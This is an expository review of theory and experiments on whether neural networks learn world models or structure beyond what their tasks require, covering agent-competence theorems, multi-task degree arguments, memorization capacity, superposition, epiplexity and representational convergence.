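Grimm and colleagues interpret several successful systems, including the game-playing program MuZero, as applications of this principle. They tested the principle on small control problems with models of limited capacity. Training the models to match Bellman updates generally led to better policies than training them to predict transitions as accurately as possible, especially when capacity was most limited. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), models are usually learned without regard to their intended use, which can waste effort on irrelevant aspects of the environment.

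Some of these requirements imply others, but none of the implications holds in reverse. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) shows that a representation good enough to predict the next observation and the reward is also good enough to predict the reward and its own next state, which is the bisimulation requirement. This result assumes that the representation can be updated one observation at a time, as in a recurrent network. A representation that meets the bisimulation requirement is also good enough to predict the best achievable return from each action.

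Representing value can require fewer distinctions between states than bisimulation does. Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 now, another gives a reward of 2 on the next step, and the discount factor γ is ½. Both states have a value of 1, so a representation of value alone may merge them, but bisimulation keeps them separate because their immediate rewards differ. An agent that only has to choose well needs even less information, because it only has to know which action is best.

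The loss may therefore require information that the job doesn't. If engineers train a driving network partly to reconstruct its camera images, the network needs information about the clouds to minimize that loss, but not to drive. This difference mattered in Vakalis's experiments, where models had to reconstruct images and also predict a target built from four hidden quantities. When a conspicuous distractor dominated the images, probes could recover as many independent directions as the target had independent values, from one to four. But in another environment, where all four quantities were visible in every frame, models trained only on reconstruction represented all four.

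### Three kinds of excess

Once we state what a task requires, we can distinguish surplus structure, which exceeds that requirement, from structure that is only unrequested (absent from the target output) or only unused (readable, but does not affect the output). Each kind of excess can occur without the other two. In the table, the task is b₁ XOR b₂ and the standard is perfect accuracy, except in the second row.

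| Structure | Unrequested | Surplus | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ and b₂, in a layer that can only copy bits | yes | no | no |
| The exact answer, when 75% accuracy is enough | no | in part | no |
| The answer, in a unit whose connection to the output has zero weight | no | no | yes |
| b₃, which changes the network's confidence but never its answer | yes | yes | no |
| b₄, which later layers ignore | yes | yes | yes |

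The network in the third row computes the answer but still performs at chance, because nothing passes the answer on. It doesn't use the information, but a network that met the standard would need it. Something similar may be true of the language models that inferred what the sender of a message wanted but failed to act on it.

If a network already meets the standard, any unused copy of a piece of information is surplus, because deleting it would not change the output.

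The fourth row is like the robot that swerves slightly at a red sofa. An intervention would correctly show that the network uses b₃, but whether the task needs b₃ depends on how well another network could perform without it.

### Structure that might help later

b₃ still counts as surplus for the original task, even though it became necessary when the task changed. If information counted as necessary because it might be useful one day, nothing would be surplus.

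Grimm and colleagues' mathematics makes the objection precise. As we add policies and value functions, the set of acceptable models can only shrink. In an environment with S states, A actions and known rewards, m independent policies and k independent functions leave a set of acceptable transition models with at most S(SA − mk) dimensions. For ten states and two actions, two policies and three functions leave up to 140 dimensions in which the model can be wrong. With two policies and ten functions, none are left, and only the true model is acceptable. An agent that has to be ready for every policy and every value function therefore needs a perfect model of its environment, and nothing in that model is surplus. In the four-bit case, four questions, one about each bit, are enough to require the whole input.

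This proves less than it seems, because the objection relies on an unstated change of task. If every possible task counts, every network is required to represent everything about its environment, and we can no longer say that one driving network stores irrelevant information about clouds and another doesn't. We therefore have to specify the task before we can say whether a network represents more than it needs.

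The fixed task may include more than one kind of question. Suppose half the questions ask for b₁ XOR b₂ and half ask for b₃. A layer computed before the network sees the question needs to hold 2 bits, the answers to both. If the network sees the question first, its last layer needs only the 1 bit that answers it.

The objection is stronger when the task stays the same and the inputs change. Suppose b₁ and b₂ matched in every training example. A network that ignored its input would have scored perfectly, so storing the two bits was surplus for that data, but the task requires both on later inputs where they differ. Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem doesn't settle such cases either, because two minimal predictors may disagree about histories that never occur in the data. Later usefulness can't explain why the network stored the bits, since training adjusted the weights using only the earlier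 examples. If it stored them anyway, the cause must be something else, such as the architecture, the starting weights or the training procedure.

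## Theorems on when tasks call for a world model

When a task involves only four bits, we can work out by hand what it requires. But researchers have disagreed for decades about whether agents that act in the world need a world model at all to be competent, and several have tried to settle the question with proofs.

### An old dispute

In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, devices that respond to a system's changing state to keep some outcome steady. According to their theorem, any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must be isomorphic with the system, meaning that its structure exactly matches the system's. Engineers had previously treated building a model of the system as optional. Conant and Ashby concluded from the theorem that a living brain, so far as it succeeds as a regulator for survival, must learn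 by forming models of its environment.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the proof supports much less than that. Under several strong assumptions, the proof shows that a regulator that succeeds in keeping the entropy of the outcome low must have a deterministic policy, with one fixed response to each state. For example, a greenhouse regulator might heat in cold weather and open the vents in hot weather. This pairing of weather with responses is the supposed model. But in an underground greenhouse, a regulator might keep the temperature steady by leaving the vents shut in all weathers. Its policy is also deterministic, so it would count as a model of the weather even though it ignores the weather.

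The premises also fit trained networks poorly. Training lowers a loss, which is different from making outcomes predictable (a greenhouse that is always frozen has a perfectly predictable temperature). Networks rarely reach the lowest possible loss, and a trained network isn't necessarily the simplest one that performs as well. For example, the network trained on Amazon reviews stored information about sentiment redundantly across many units.

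The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite position in *Intelligence without representation* (1991), proposing that the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues summarise his view as the claim that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from a loop of perception and action, without explicit representations. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can cover a room without a floor plan by turning whenever its bumper touches something. Richens and colleagues grant that the success of model-free systems across many tasks has largely supported Brooks's view, but they also see growing evidence that such systems learn implicit world models.

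### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Their own theorem is about agents that can pursue many different goals. It makes assumptions about the environment, the goals and how competent the agent is, but none about the agent's architecture or training.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change. The agent can always see the current state, and it can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions.

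A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of goals in it. A goal can also consist of several alternative sequences, and completing any one of them is enough.

The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far. It counts as competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is a failure rate. For example, if the best possible agent could repair a machine 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must repair it at least 60% of the time.

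From these premises, Richens and colleagues show how to recover a transition model by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first action. Suppose the vacuum cleaner is in the hall, and driving forwards takes it over a door sill into the kitchen with an unknown probability p. We offer it two alternatives:

- beep, then make 25 attempts at the sill and get into the kitchen at most k times
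- flash a light, then make 25 attempts at the sill and get into the kitchen more than k times.

The agent returns to the hall between attempts. It can't influence how many of the 25 attempts succeed, so it can only choose which alternative to aim for, and it reveals its choice by beeping or flashing. The number of successes, X, follows a binomial distribution with success probability p. The agent's best chance of meeting the goal is P(X ≤ k) if it beeps and P(X > k) if it flashes, so flashing is better when k is small and beeping is better when k is large. We raise k from 0 to 25 and note where the agent switches. An optimal agent switches around the median of X, which is close to 25p, so dividing the switching point by 25 estimates p.

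If p is 0.5, beeping has a 34.5% chance of success at k = 11, exactly 50% at k = 12 and 65.5% at k = 13. An optimal agent therefore starts beeping at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only within limits, because the alternative it picks must have at least (1 − δ) times the other's chance of success. Theorem 1 turns this into a bound on the error:

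|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ],

where P̂ is the estimate and P on the right is the true probability. The example has depth 51, since each of the 25 attempts involves two goals (get to the hall and drive forwards, then land in the kitchen or fail to) and the opening signal adds one more. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. That is one standard deviation of the share of heads in 25 coin tosses. The actual error in the example was only 0.02, so the bound can be quite loose.

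| True probability | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

The third row shows that an agent guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate can still reveal the probability fairly precisely, if the guarantee covers deep enough goals.

In the last row, the possible error is twice the probability. With p = 0.01, all 25 attempts will probably fail (a 78% chance), so an optimal agent beeps even at k = 0 and the estimate is zero. The agent would respond to these queries the same way for any p below about 0.027. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents, or agents with a limited horizon, do not need to learn every rare transition.

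That conclusion needs a qualification. Suppose the only door into a room opens one time in a hundred. The best possible agent keeps trying and eventually gets in. An agent that treated the door as permanently shut would never try, so its failure rate on the goal of entering the room would be 1. To do better, an agent needs to represent the rare transition, though it can be badly wrong about how rare it is.

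### Agents that look one step ahead

Theorem 2 covers myopic agents, which only have to achieve goals at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, an observer can't use its policy to bound any individual transition probability. To get into the kitchen on the next step, the vacuum cleaner only has to pick the action most likely to take it there. Driving forwards is the best choice whether it works 90% of the time and turning works 80%, or it works 1% of the time and turning never works.

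A myopic agent's choices do show how actions compare, for instance that driving forwards is at least as likely to reach the kitchen as turning is. But these comparisons alone are not enough to simulate the environment.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the extraction on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth up to 50, the mean error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The extraction worked even though all the agents failed completely on some goals, which meant that Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them.

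This is good evidence that the method tolerates uneven competence, but it isn't evidence that networks form transition models, because the researchers built each agent to learn an explicit table of transitions and plan with it. The extraction procedure had no access to that table.

An agent needs to know more to adapt to new environments than to new goals. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Transition probabilities don't always determine a causal model, because if two variables change in the same time step, the probabilities usually fit either direction of cause and effect. An agent that plans with these probabilities can still achieve every goal in the current environment, but it may fail if someone changes one of the two variables directly.

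### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the premises, that the agent is deterministic and that it sees the full state.

An agent that randomises could choose between the beep and the flash by tossing a coin, without knowing p. Whatever p is, this strategy has at least half the best possible chance of success. The behaviour of an agent with a failure rate of ½ therefore needn't carry any information about p, and the new theorem requires δ to be below ½. Its bound is also weaker than the one for deterministic agents. With p = 0.5, 25 attempts and δ = 0, it allows an error of about 0.18, compared with 0.1 for a deterministic agent.

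The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, and even when it sees nothing. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive but explains that the goals have no time limit, so a blind vacuum cleaner that moves at random will eventually complete its 25 attempts at the sill. It doesn't have to navigate, and it may achieve the goal without any sign that it has. The only decision that matters is whether to beep or flash at the start, and that depends on p.

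The result therefore relies on goals that refer to true states. If goals referred to observations instead, and every state looked the same, the optimal policy would not depend on the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent has to handle. Each of the original either-or goals lists every possible order of successes and failures, which for 25 attempts means about 33.5 million sequences. Goals with just two sequences are enough, such as getting either one success at the sill or m failures in a row. If p is 0.25, an optimal agent will aim for four failures (a 31.6% chance) rather than one success, but for one success rather than five failures (23.7%). Those two choices show that p is between about 0.245 and 0.276.

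With goals this short, it is easier to see how much the theorem assumes by assuming competence. Each query amounts to asking which of two events is more probable, and the answer depends only on p. So the theorem is close to the claim that an agent must encode the odds if it correctly answers enough questions about them. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot that is excellent at cleaning but very bad at aiming for at most 12 successes out of 25. Richens and colleagues think that competence at other, perhaps more ordinary, sets of tasks would also require a world model, but they leave finding those sets to future work.

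Brooks's position still holds for agents with narrow or immediate goals, but it is less convincing for agents with many long-range goals. A robot can find out where it is by looking, so it has little need to store its location. However, it can't observe the outcomes of actions it hasn't yet taken, and choosing between long plans depends on those outcomes.

### Which solution is cheapest

The theorems so far are about what competent behaviour implies, regardless of how the agent acquired it. In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) instead ask which solution training would select when several solve the task equally well.

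The theorems assume that d binary latent variables generate the input through an invertible function, so the input determines the latents. All bits take the values +1 and −1. Any function of such bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of different bits, and the function's degree is the number of bits in the longest product. Copying a bit has degree 1. XOR has degree 2, because the product x₁x₂ is −1 exactly when the two bits differ.

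A solution's complexity is the sum of the degrees of its stages, with each output of a stage counted separately. A direct solution computes the answer from the input in one stage. A solution through a world model first computes a representation Φ with d outputs, such as the latents themselves, and then applies a second function g to Φ to get the answer.

For a single task, the simplest direct solution is never more complex than one that goes through a world model. Suppose the input consists of three latents and the task is the XOR of two of them. The direct solution has complexity 2. A solution that first represents all three latents has complexity 5, because representing them adds 3 to the 2 for the XOR.

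Each term of g is a product of some of the outputs of Φ. Multiplying these out gives a direct solution whose degree is at most the sum of the degrees of Φ's outputs. A direct solution is therefore no more complex than Φ alone, and a solution that goes through Φ also has the complexity of g.

With several tasks, the network pays for Φ only once. Let the saving on a task be the degree of its direct solution minus the degree of its g. Then

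(cost of direct solutions) − (cost with a shared Φ) ≥ (sum of the savings) − d².

The term d² is the largest possible sum of degrees for Φ, which has d outputs of degree at most d. Suppose there are three latent variables, and each task has degree 3 when solved directly but degree 1 given Φ. For four tasks, the degrees sum to 12 when solved directly and to at most 13 with the shared representation. For five tasks, the sums are 15 and at most 14. By this bound, sharing gives a lower sum from five tasks on, and fewer tasks can be enough if the degrees of Φ sum to less than 9.

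Zhang, Chen and Chen suggest that next-token prediction works like a large number of tasks at once, in which case language models would benefit from sharing a representation across those tasks. A shared representation doesn't help with reconstructing the input, because copying each bit already has degree 1 and can't be made simpler.

None of this guarantees that the shared representation consists of the true latents. If the tasks are a uniform random sample of all possible functions, every representation that preserves the information is equally efficient on average in the long run. But if tasks that are simple functions of the latents are more common, the most efficient solution recovers the latents themselves, apart from their order and sign, as the number of tasks goes to infinity.

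That proof requires some of the tasks to have degree 1 in the latents, so the correct output is sometimes a latent variable itself. The tasks therefore partly require the structure directly. Zhang, Chen and Chen point out that these degree-1 tasks can be exponentially rare, and conjecture that the proof doesn't need them in many settings.

They also prove that recovering the latents can be useful later. Suppose training includes only cases where few of the latents are −1. For certain complicated tasks, a direct solution that is perfect on those cases has a mean squared error above 1 on the full range of cases, which is worse than always answering 0. A solution through the latents makes no errors. But usefulness after training can't explain why training would produce the representation.

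### Do networks minimise degree?

This account depends on a low-degree bias, the assumption that training finds the solution with the lowest total degree. Zhang, Chen and Chen cite earlier studies in which various networks favoured low-degree functions of binary inputs. But those studies concern the degree of the complete function from input to output, and a direct solution computes the same function as one that uses a world model. The two solutions differ only in how they divide the work into stages, so the cited studies don't test the assumption.

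Degree is also an odd measure of how easily a real network can compute a function. The direct solution to XOR is a single stage with degree 2, but a network of threshold units needs two layers for it, as in the four-bit example. Such a network therefore computes intermediate results even for one task, and these may or may not resemble the latent variables.

Zhang, Chen and Chen partly address this by letting the architecture change which functions count as simple. If the architecture's natural building blocks have the same degrees as the products of bits, the latents are still recovered. If they don't, the simplest solution may scramble the latents in a complicated way. A small experiment of theirs shows that the building blocks matter. Ordinary networks fitted polynomials well within the training range but extended them badly beyond it. When the researchers replaced the usual non-linear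 functions in half of the units with copying or squaring, the networks extended the polynomials much better.

### When the answers fix the hidden state

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about breadth without assuming anything about what training favours. In their set-up, the hidden state is a point in a space of D dimensions. A network receives a series of noisy measurements of the point, scrambled by a fixed non-linear function that loses no information. It then answers N yes-or-no questions, each about which side of a straight boundary the point lies on.

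The theorem applies to an optimal network, one that outputs the correct probability of "yes" for each question given the measurements so far. The network's internal state must encode the best estimate of the point if the measurements are noisy, there are at least as many questions as dimensions, and the boundaries face in enough different directions to span the space.

Each probability gives the estimate's distance from a boundary, because the probability that the point is on a given side should be near 50% when the estimate is close to the boundary and near 0% or 100% when it is far away. Suppose there are two dimensions, the boundaries are the two axes, and the noise after averaging has a standard deviation of 0.1. A probability of 84% that the point is to the right of the vertical axis puts the estimate one standard deviation, or 0.1, to the right. A probability of 2.3% that the point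 is above the horizontal axis puts the estimate two standard deviations, or 0.2, below it, so the estimate must be (0.1, −0.2).

The noise is essential because without it, an optimal network would assign each answer a probability of 0 or 1, so its outputs would give only the side and not the distance.

If the output uses the usual S-shaped function, the estimate is also approximately a linear function of the state that feeds the output, so a linear probe should find it. Vafidis and colleagues confirmed this in trained recurrent networks. The guarantee weakens gradually as a network's errors grow. If the errors on different questions are independent and average zero, the error in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

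In this case we know where the world model is, but only because the task nearly requires it. Inverting the S-shaped function on each output and taking a linear combination of the results gives the coordinates. If we count that readout as simple, the world model fails Li and colleagues' "emergent" condition. The training labels don't include the coordinates, but accurate probabilities for enough questions contain the same information.

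### From a required model to a surplus one

Richens and colleagues' theorem gives no such location. The either-or queries would recover the transition probabilities even from a table that listed the right action for every goal and history, although no entry would contain a probability. Their test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Finding the switching point for one combination among 25 attempts takes about five queries if we halve the range each time, so recovering the complete model takes about 10,000. This procedure is very different from the readout Li and colleagues require, which is a simple function of the activations that one input produces.

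Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one, for instance to plan. They also argue that the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode the model, since the policy is a function of the activations. This is true of the activations for many goals taken together, but for any one goal the activations only have to determine a single action. A researcher who probes a capable agent while it pursues that goal may therefore find no trace of p.

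Where these theorems show that a task requires a world model, the model isn't surplus, at least up to the accuracy the goals require, even if no engineer asked for it.

For narrow tasks, the results offer little reason to expect a world model that the task doesn't need. An optimal myopic agent doesn't need transition probabilities, but Theorem 2 leaves open whether a network trained on myopic goals would learn them anyway. The single-task theorem of Zhang, Chen and Chen implies that a network trained on one task shouldn't build a separate representation of the latents, provided that training minimises degree. A detailed world model in a network trained on one narrow task would therefore be evidence that training doesn't minimise degree, unless the task actually contained many tasks.

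## How much structure a network can hold and takes in from data

A network can only contain a world model that it has room for, whatever kind of solution training favours. At least three things limit that room. The network can express only some functions; a single threshold unit, for example, cannot compute XOR. Its weights can store only a limited number of bits after training, and its activations can distinguish only a limited number of situations while it processes an input.

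The range of functions a network can express, the amount of information its weights can store, and the amount its activations hold at one time are different quantities, and a network can have plenty of one and little of another. Results about expressible functions often treat weights as exact real numbers, and the digits of one such number could encode any finite amount of data. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) therefore counts both the parameters and the bits each one needs. A network that stores a million birthdays in its weights needs only one of them in its activations to answer a question about one person's birthday.

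### Bits stored in the weights

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much language models can store by training them on facts about invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li drew each name at random from 160 million possibilities and gave each person a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Those six attributes together contain 47.6 bits of information. They wrote the facts as short English biographies and trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters until each fact had appeared 1,000 times.

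They then added up the loss on only the tokens that carry facts. There are 263 possible employers, so a model that is certain of the right one has a loss log₂ 263, or about 8 bits, lower than a model that guesses. A theorem converts these reductions in loss into a lower bound on the information in the weights. For 10 million people, a perfect model must hold about 516 million bits, including 4 bits per person for knowing which names exist. The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter and none exceeded 2.3, so that dataset needs roughly 260 million parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

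*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on data with no facts or grammar. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The amount memorised from a sequence is 704 minus the bits needed to encode it using the trained model's predictions. As the dataset grew, the total memorised levelled off at a ceiling roughly proportional to the model's size. The ceiling averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so most of the added precision stored no data. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94, so the paper's headline figure of 3.6 is a rough average.

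Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is 2 bits per parameter and Morris and colleagues' is 3.6, more likely because the teams counted different things than because of quantization, which means rounding the weights to fewer digits. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn English sentences, which their figure does not count. Morris and colleagues attribute the lower figure to quantization, but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from losses and only later checked that rounding the weights to 8 bits left it unchanged. The amount of training differed too. Each of Morris and colleagues' runs processed about 2 billion sequences, and about 36,000 sequences are enough to fill a model with 7 million parameters, so it would see each one more than 50,000 times. However, Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that longer training would raise their figure, and neither team ran both measurements on the same models.

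Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers trained to memorise a random label for each four-token input. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2–4 bits, which fits the first two estimates but not Song and Ye's. The figure makes more sense as a property of an architecture, a dataset and a training procedure together than as a constant of neural networks. The measurements are also lower bounds on capacity, since gradient descent may miss weights that would store more.

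### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which they call superposition. A feature here is a property of the input that has its own direction in the layer's space of activations. For example, a layer with two units has a two-dimensional space of activations but can represent more than two features.

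Suppose we place three features, A, B and C, 120° apart in a plane. Each active feature adds an arrow of length 1 in its own direction. To read a feature, we measure how far the total extends along the feature's direction. Since the cosine of 120° is −½, an active feature contributes 1 to its own reading and −½ to each of the others. A unit that replaces negative readings with 0 removes some of this interference.

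| Active features | Readings for A, B, C | After replacing negatives with 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features, A, B and C, in superposition, using evenly spaced directions. A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly, two active together are recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, at least two are active together on only 0.03% of inputs. A layer that gave A and B a dimension each and dropped C would be wrong on 1%. The two layouts make errors equally often when each feature is active half the time, and superposition makes fewer errors when features are rarer than that.

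*Toy Models of Superposition* also includes a network that computes absolute values on superposed features, so a network can compute with such features as well as store them. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), a layer tended to represent a feature at nearly full strength or leave it out, and frequent features were more likely to be represented. Changing the weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights during training, changed the degree of superposition.

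A layer can represent more features than it has units, and an extra feature that is rarely active interferes little with the others. A narrow layer is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks structure its task doesn't need.

### How much structure the data offers

Storage capacity is only a ceiling. Epiplexity, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues propose in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measures how much a learner can take in from a dataset. It starts from a message in two parts. To send a dataset X, we first send a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset. We then send X itself, encoded with those probabilities, which takes log₂ 1/P(X) bits. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, P* is the one that minimises the expected total length,

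|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The length of the best program, |P*|, is the epiplexity, which measures structure. Apparent randomness is measured by the time-bounded entropy, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, encoding 1,000 tosses takes 1,000 bits with a program written for a fair coin and about 469 bits with one that includes the bias. Including the bias is worthwhile if it makes the program 20 bits longer. A subtler pattern that adds 20 bits to the program but saves only 10 is not worth including for 1,000 tosses, but it would be for 10,000, where it would save about 100. This is why epiplexity usually grows with the size of the dataset.

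It also means that the best program contains only structure that shortens the encoded data by at least as much as it lengthens the program. A learner with that time limit and dataset needs this structure to produce the shortest message, although a narrower task might not need it.

Cellular automata show that the two quantities can vary separately. Each automaton is a row of cells that are 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits specify any such rule. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead, using three rules whose generating programs are almost identical in length. Rule 15 produced little apparent randomness or structure, rule 30 produced plenty of apparent randomness but almost no structure, and rule 54 produced a mixture of the two, with high epiplexity.

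### Two ways to estimate epiplexity

Nobody can search through all programs, so the estimates use neural networks. Both estimators measure the information in the final weights by counting the bits needed to describe the training run that produced them, because writing down every digit of the weights would overstate that information.

The simpler one uses the loss curve. If Pᵢ is the network before training step i, Zᵢ is the training example at that step and P_M is the final network, then

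|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)].

One estimate of how much structure a network takes in from data is the area between its loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 8 to 3 bits per token over the first million tokens and then stays flat, the area is ½ × 5 × 1,000,000 = 2.5 million bits. On random data the loss never falls, and on very simple data it falls almost at once, so both give small areas. The method is a heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference needn't be a bound on anything.

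The second estimator uses two networks, a teacher that learns from the real data and a student that learns from examples the teacher generates. Someone with a copy of the student can reconstruct each example from a message of about KL(teacher ‖ student) bits. This Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two networks give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. Adding it up over training gives the approximate length of a message that anyone could use to rebuild the final student. The message is an actual code for the network, but its length typically takes two to ten times as long to compute as the loss-curve estimate. The loss-curve estimate tends to be several times larger, though the two mostly rank datasets alike. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither provides a low-compute signal that could directly guide a network's training.

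### Objects that the rule never mentions

Conway's Game of Life runs on a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Under these rules alone, the grid soon fills with recognisable objects, including blocks that stay put and gliders that move one cell diagonally every four steps.

Suppose the task is to predict a 1,000 × 1,000 grid 400 steps ahead. A learner with enough computing time can apply the rule 400 times, making 400 million cell updates, and its program can be very short. If it lacks the time for this, it can do better by finding the gliders and moving each one 100 cells diagonally, but it then needs a longer program that includes a catalogue of objects, their speeds and the results of their collisions.

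Finzi and colleagues argue for this account of the Game of Life but have neither proved nor measured it. Their experiment used rule 54, which also produces moving objects, and asked networks to predict 64 steps ahead. Some networks predicted the final row directly, and others first wrote out intermediate rows. At low computing budgets, direct prediction gave the shortest two-part message, and its epiplexity at first rose with the budget. Past a threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, presumably because those networks had learned to apply the rule. This fits the argument well, but the evidence consists of message lengths rather than gliders found in the networks' activations.

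Prediction can also require a procedure that the generator never runs. In another experiment, a random table of transition probabilities generated sequences of eight symbols, and the network received the table with part of it hidden. To predict well, it had to use the visible part and estimate the rest from the sequence so far, although the generating program does no estimation. Its final loss matched that of a predictor that does both. Estimated epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

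No one requested the extra structure in these cases, but whether it is needed depends on the available compute. Good predictions require a catalogue of gliders when compute is limited, but not when a very large amount is available.

### Text and images

Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using networks with up to 160 million parameters and the same amount of computing for each. Text had the most structure, measured as epiplexity, followed by chess. The images contained the most information in total but the least structure, and over 99% of their information was random detail, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Structure was a tiny fraction of the total information even in text.

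They also estimated larger cases from published scaling laws, which are formulas that predict loss from model size and amount of data. With the constants they list and unlimited compute, their formula gives about 90 billion bits of structure for a trillion tokens of text and about 5 billion for a trillion pixels from 32 × 32 images. These estimates use the loss-curve method, so they are probably several times too high.

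Finzi and colleagues suggest that this difference helps explain why pre-training on text transfers so broadly to other tasks. But part of the difference comes from the format of the data. When a separate program first converts the images into more abstract codes, the same formula gives about 14 billion bits for a trillion codes. When a network reads an image pixel by pixel, most of its loss comes from fine detail, so the comparison applies to text and images in the formats these networks receive.

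The order of the data also affects how much structure a network takes in. Networks that saw the final position of a chess game before its moves had higher loss and higher epiplexity than networks that saw the moves first. After further training, they were better at judging which side was ahead but about equally good at chess puzzles. The extra structure helped with only one of the two new tasks, which is consistent with Finzi and colleagues' warning that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant.

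### Does spare capacity produce excess?

A network may have room for more structure than its task needs, but that does not show that it contains any extra. A network with a million parameters may be able to store two million bits and still contain nothing beyond what computing b₁ XOR b₂ requires. Anyone who expects extra structure has to explain why training would use the spare capacity and what it would store there.

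A larger network may use its extra capacity to model reality. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distances between data points more similarly. They hypothesise that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms, and discuss several possible causes. Size could be one because larger networks can express more functions, so if one representation suits the data best, each network is more likely to come close to it. But larger networks also have more ways to solve the task with a different representation, so this explanation works only if training favours some solutions over others. Training on a wide range of tasks could help narrow the solutions, as in the multi-task theorem.

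The main evidence for convergence is overlap between nearest neighbours. With 1,000 captioned photographs, researchers can list the ten photographs that a vision model places closest to each one, and the ten captions that a language model places closest to its caption. They then count the matches between the two lists. Unrelated models would share about one neighbour in a hundred.

Scores like this need a baseline because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and keep the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so larger networks have more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for such effects by comparing the scores with those from shuffled data. According to the summary in *What Converges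 in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), global similarity then largely stopped growing with model size. Larger models were still more alike in which items they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for picking the best layer can itself remove the global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

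*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks were more alike (0.864 on a standard measure of global similarity) than trained ones (0.612). Shared architecture therefore accounts for part of the resemblance. The paper attributes all the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics, but the two scores can't establish that, because trained networks may be alike in different ways from untrained ones. Shared data statistics are also close to what the hypothesis claims on the modest reading in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which is that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations.

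Even firm evidence that vision and language models converge on similar representations would do little to show that they learn more structure than their tasks need. A photograph and its caption describe the same scene, so both models may need the same facts for their separate tasks. These comparisons also leave out transition models, which predict how a state changes, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that convergence among them remains largely unexplored.

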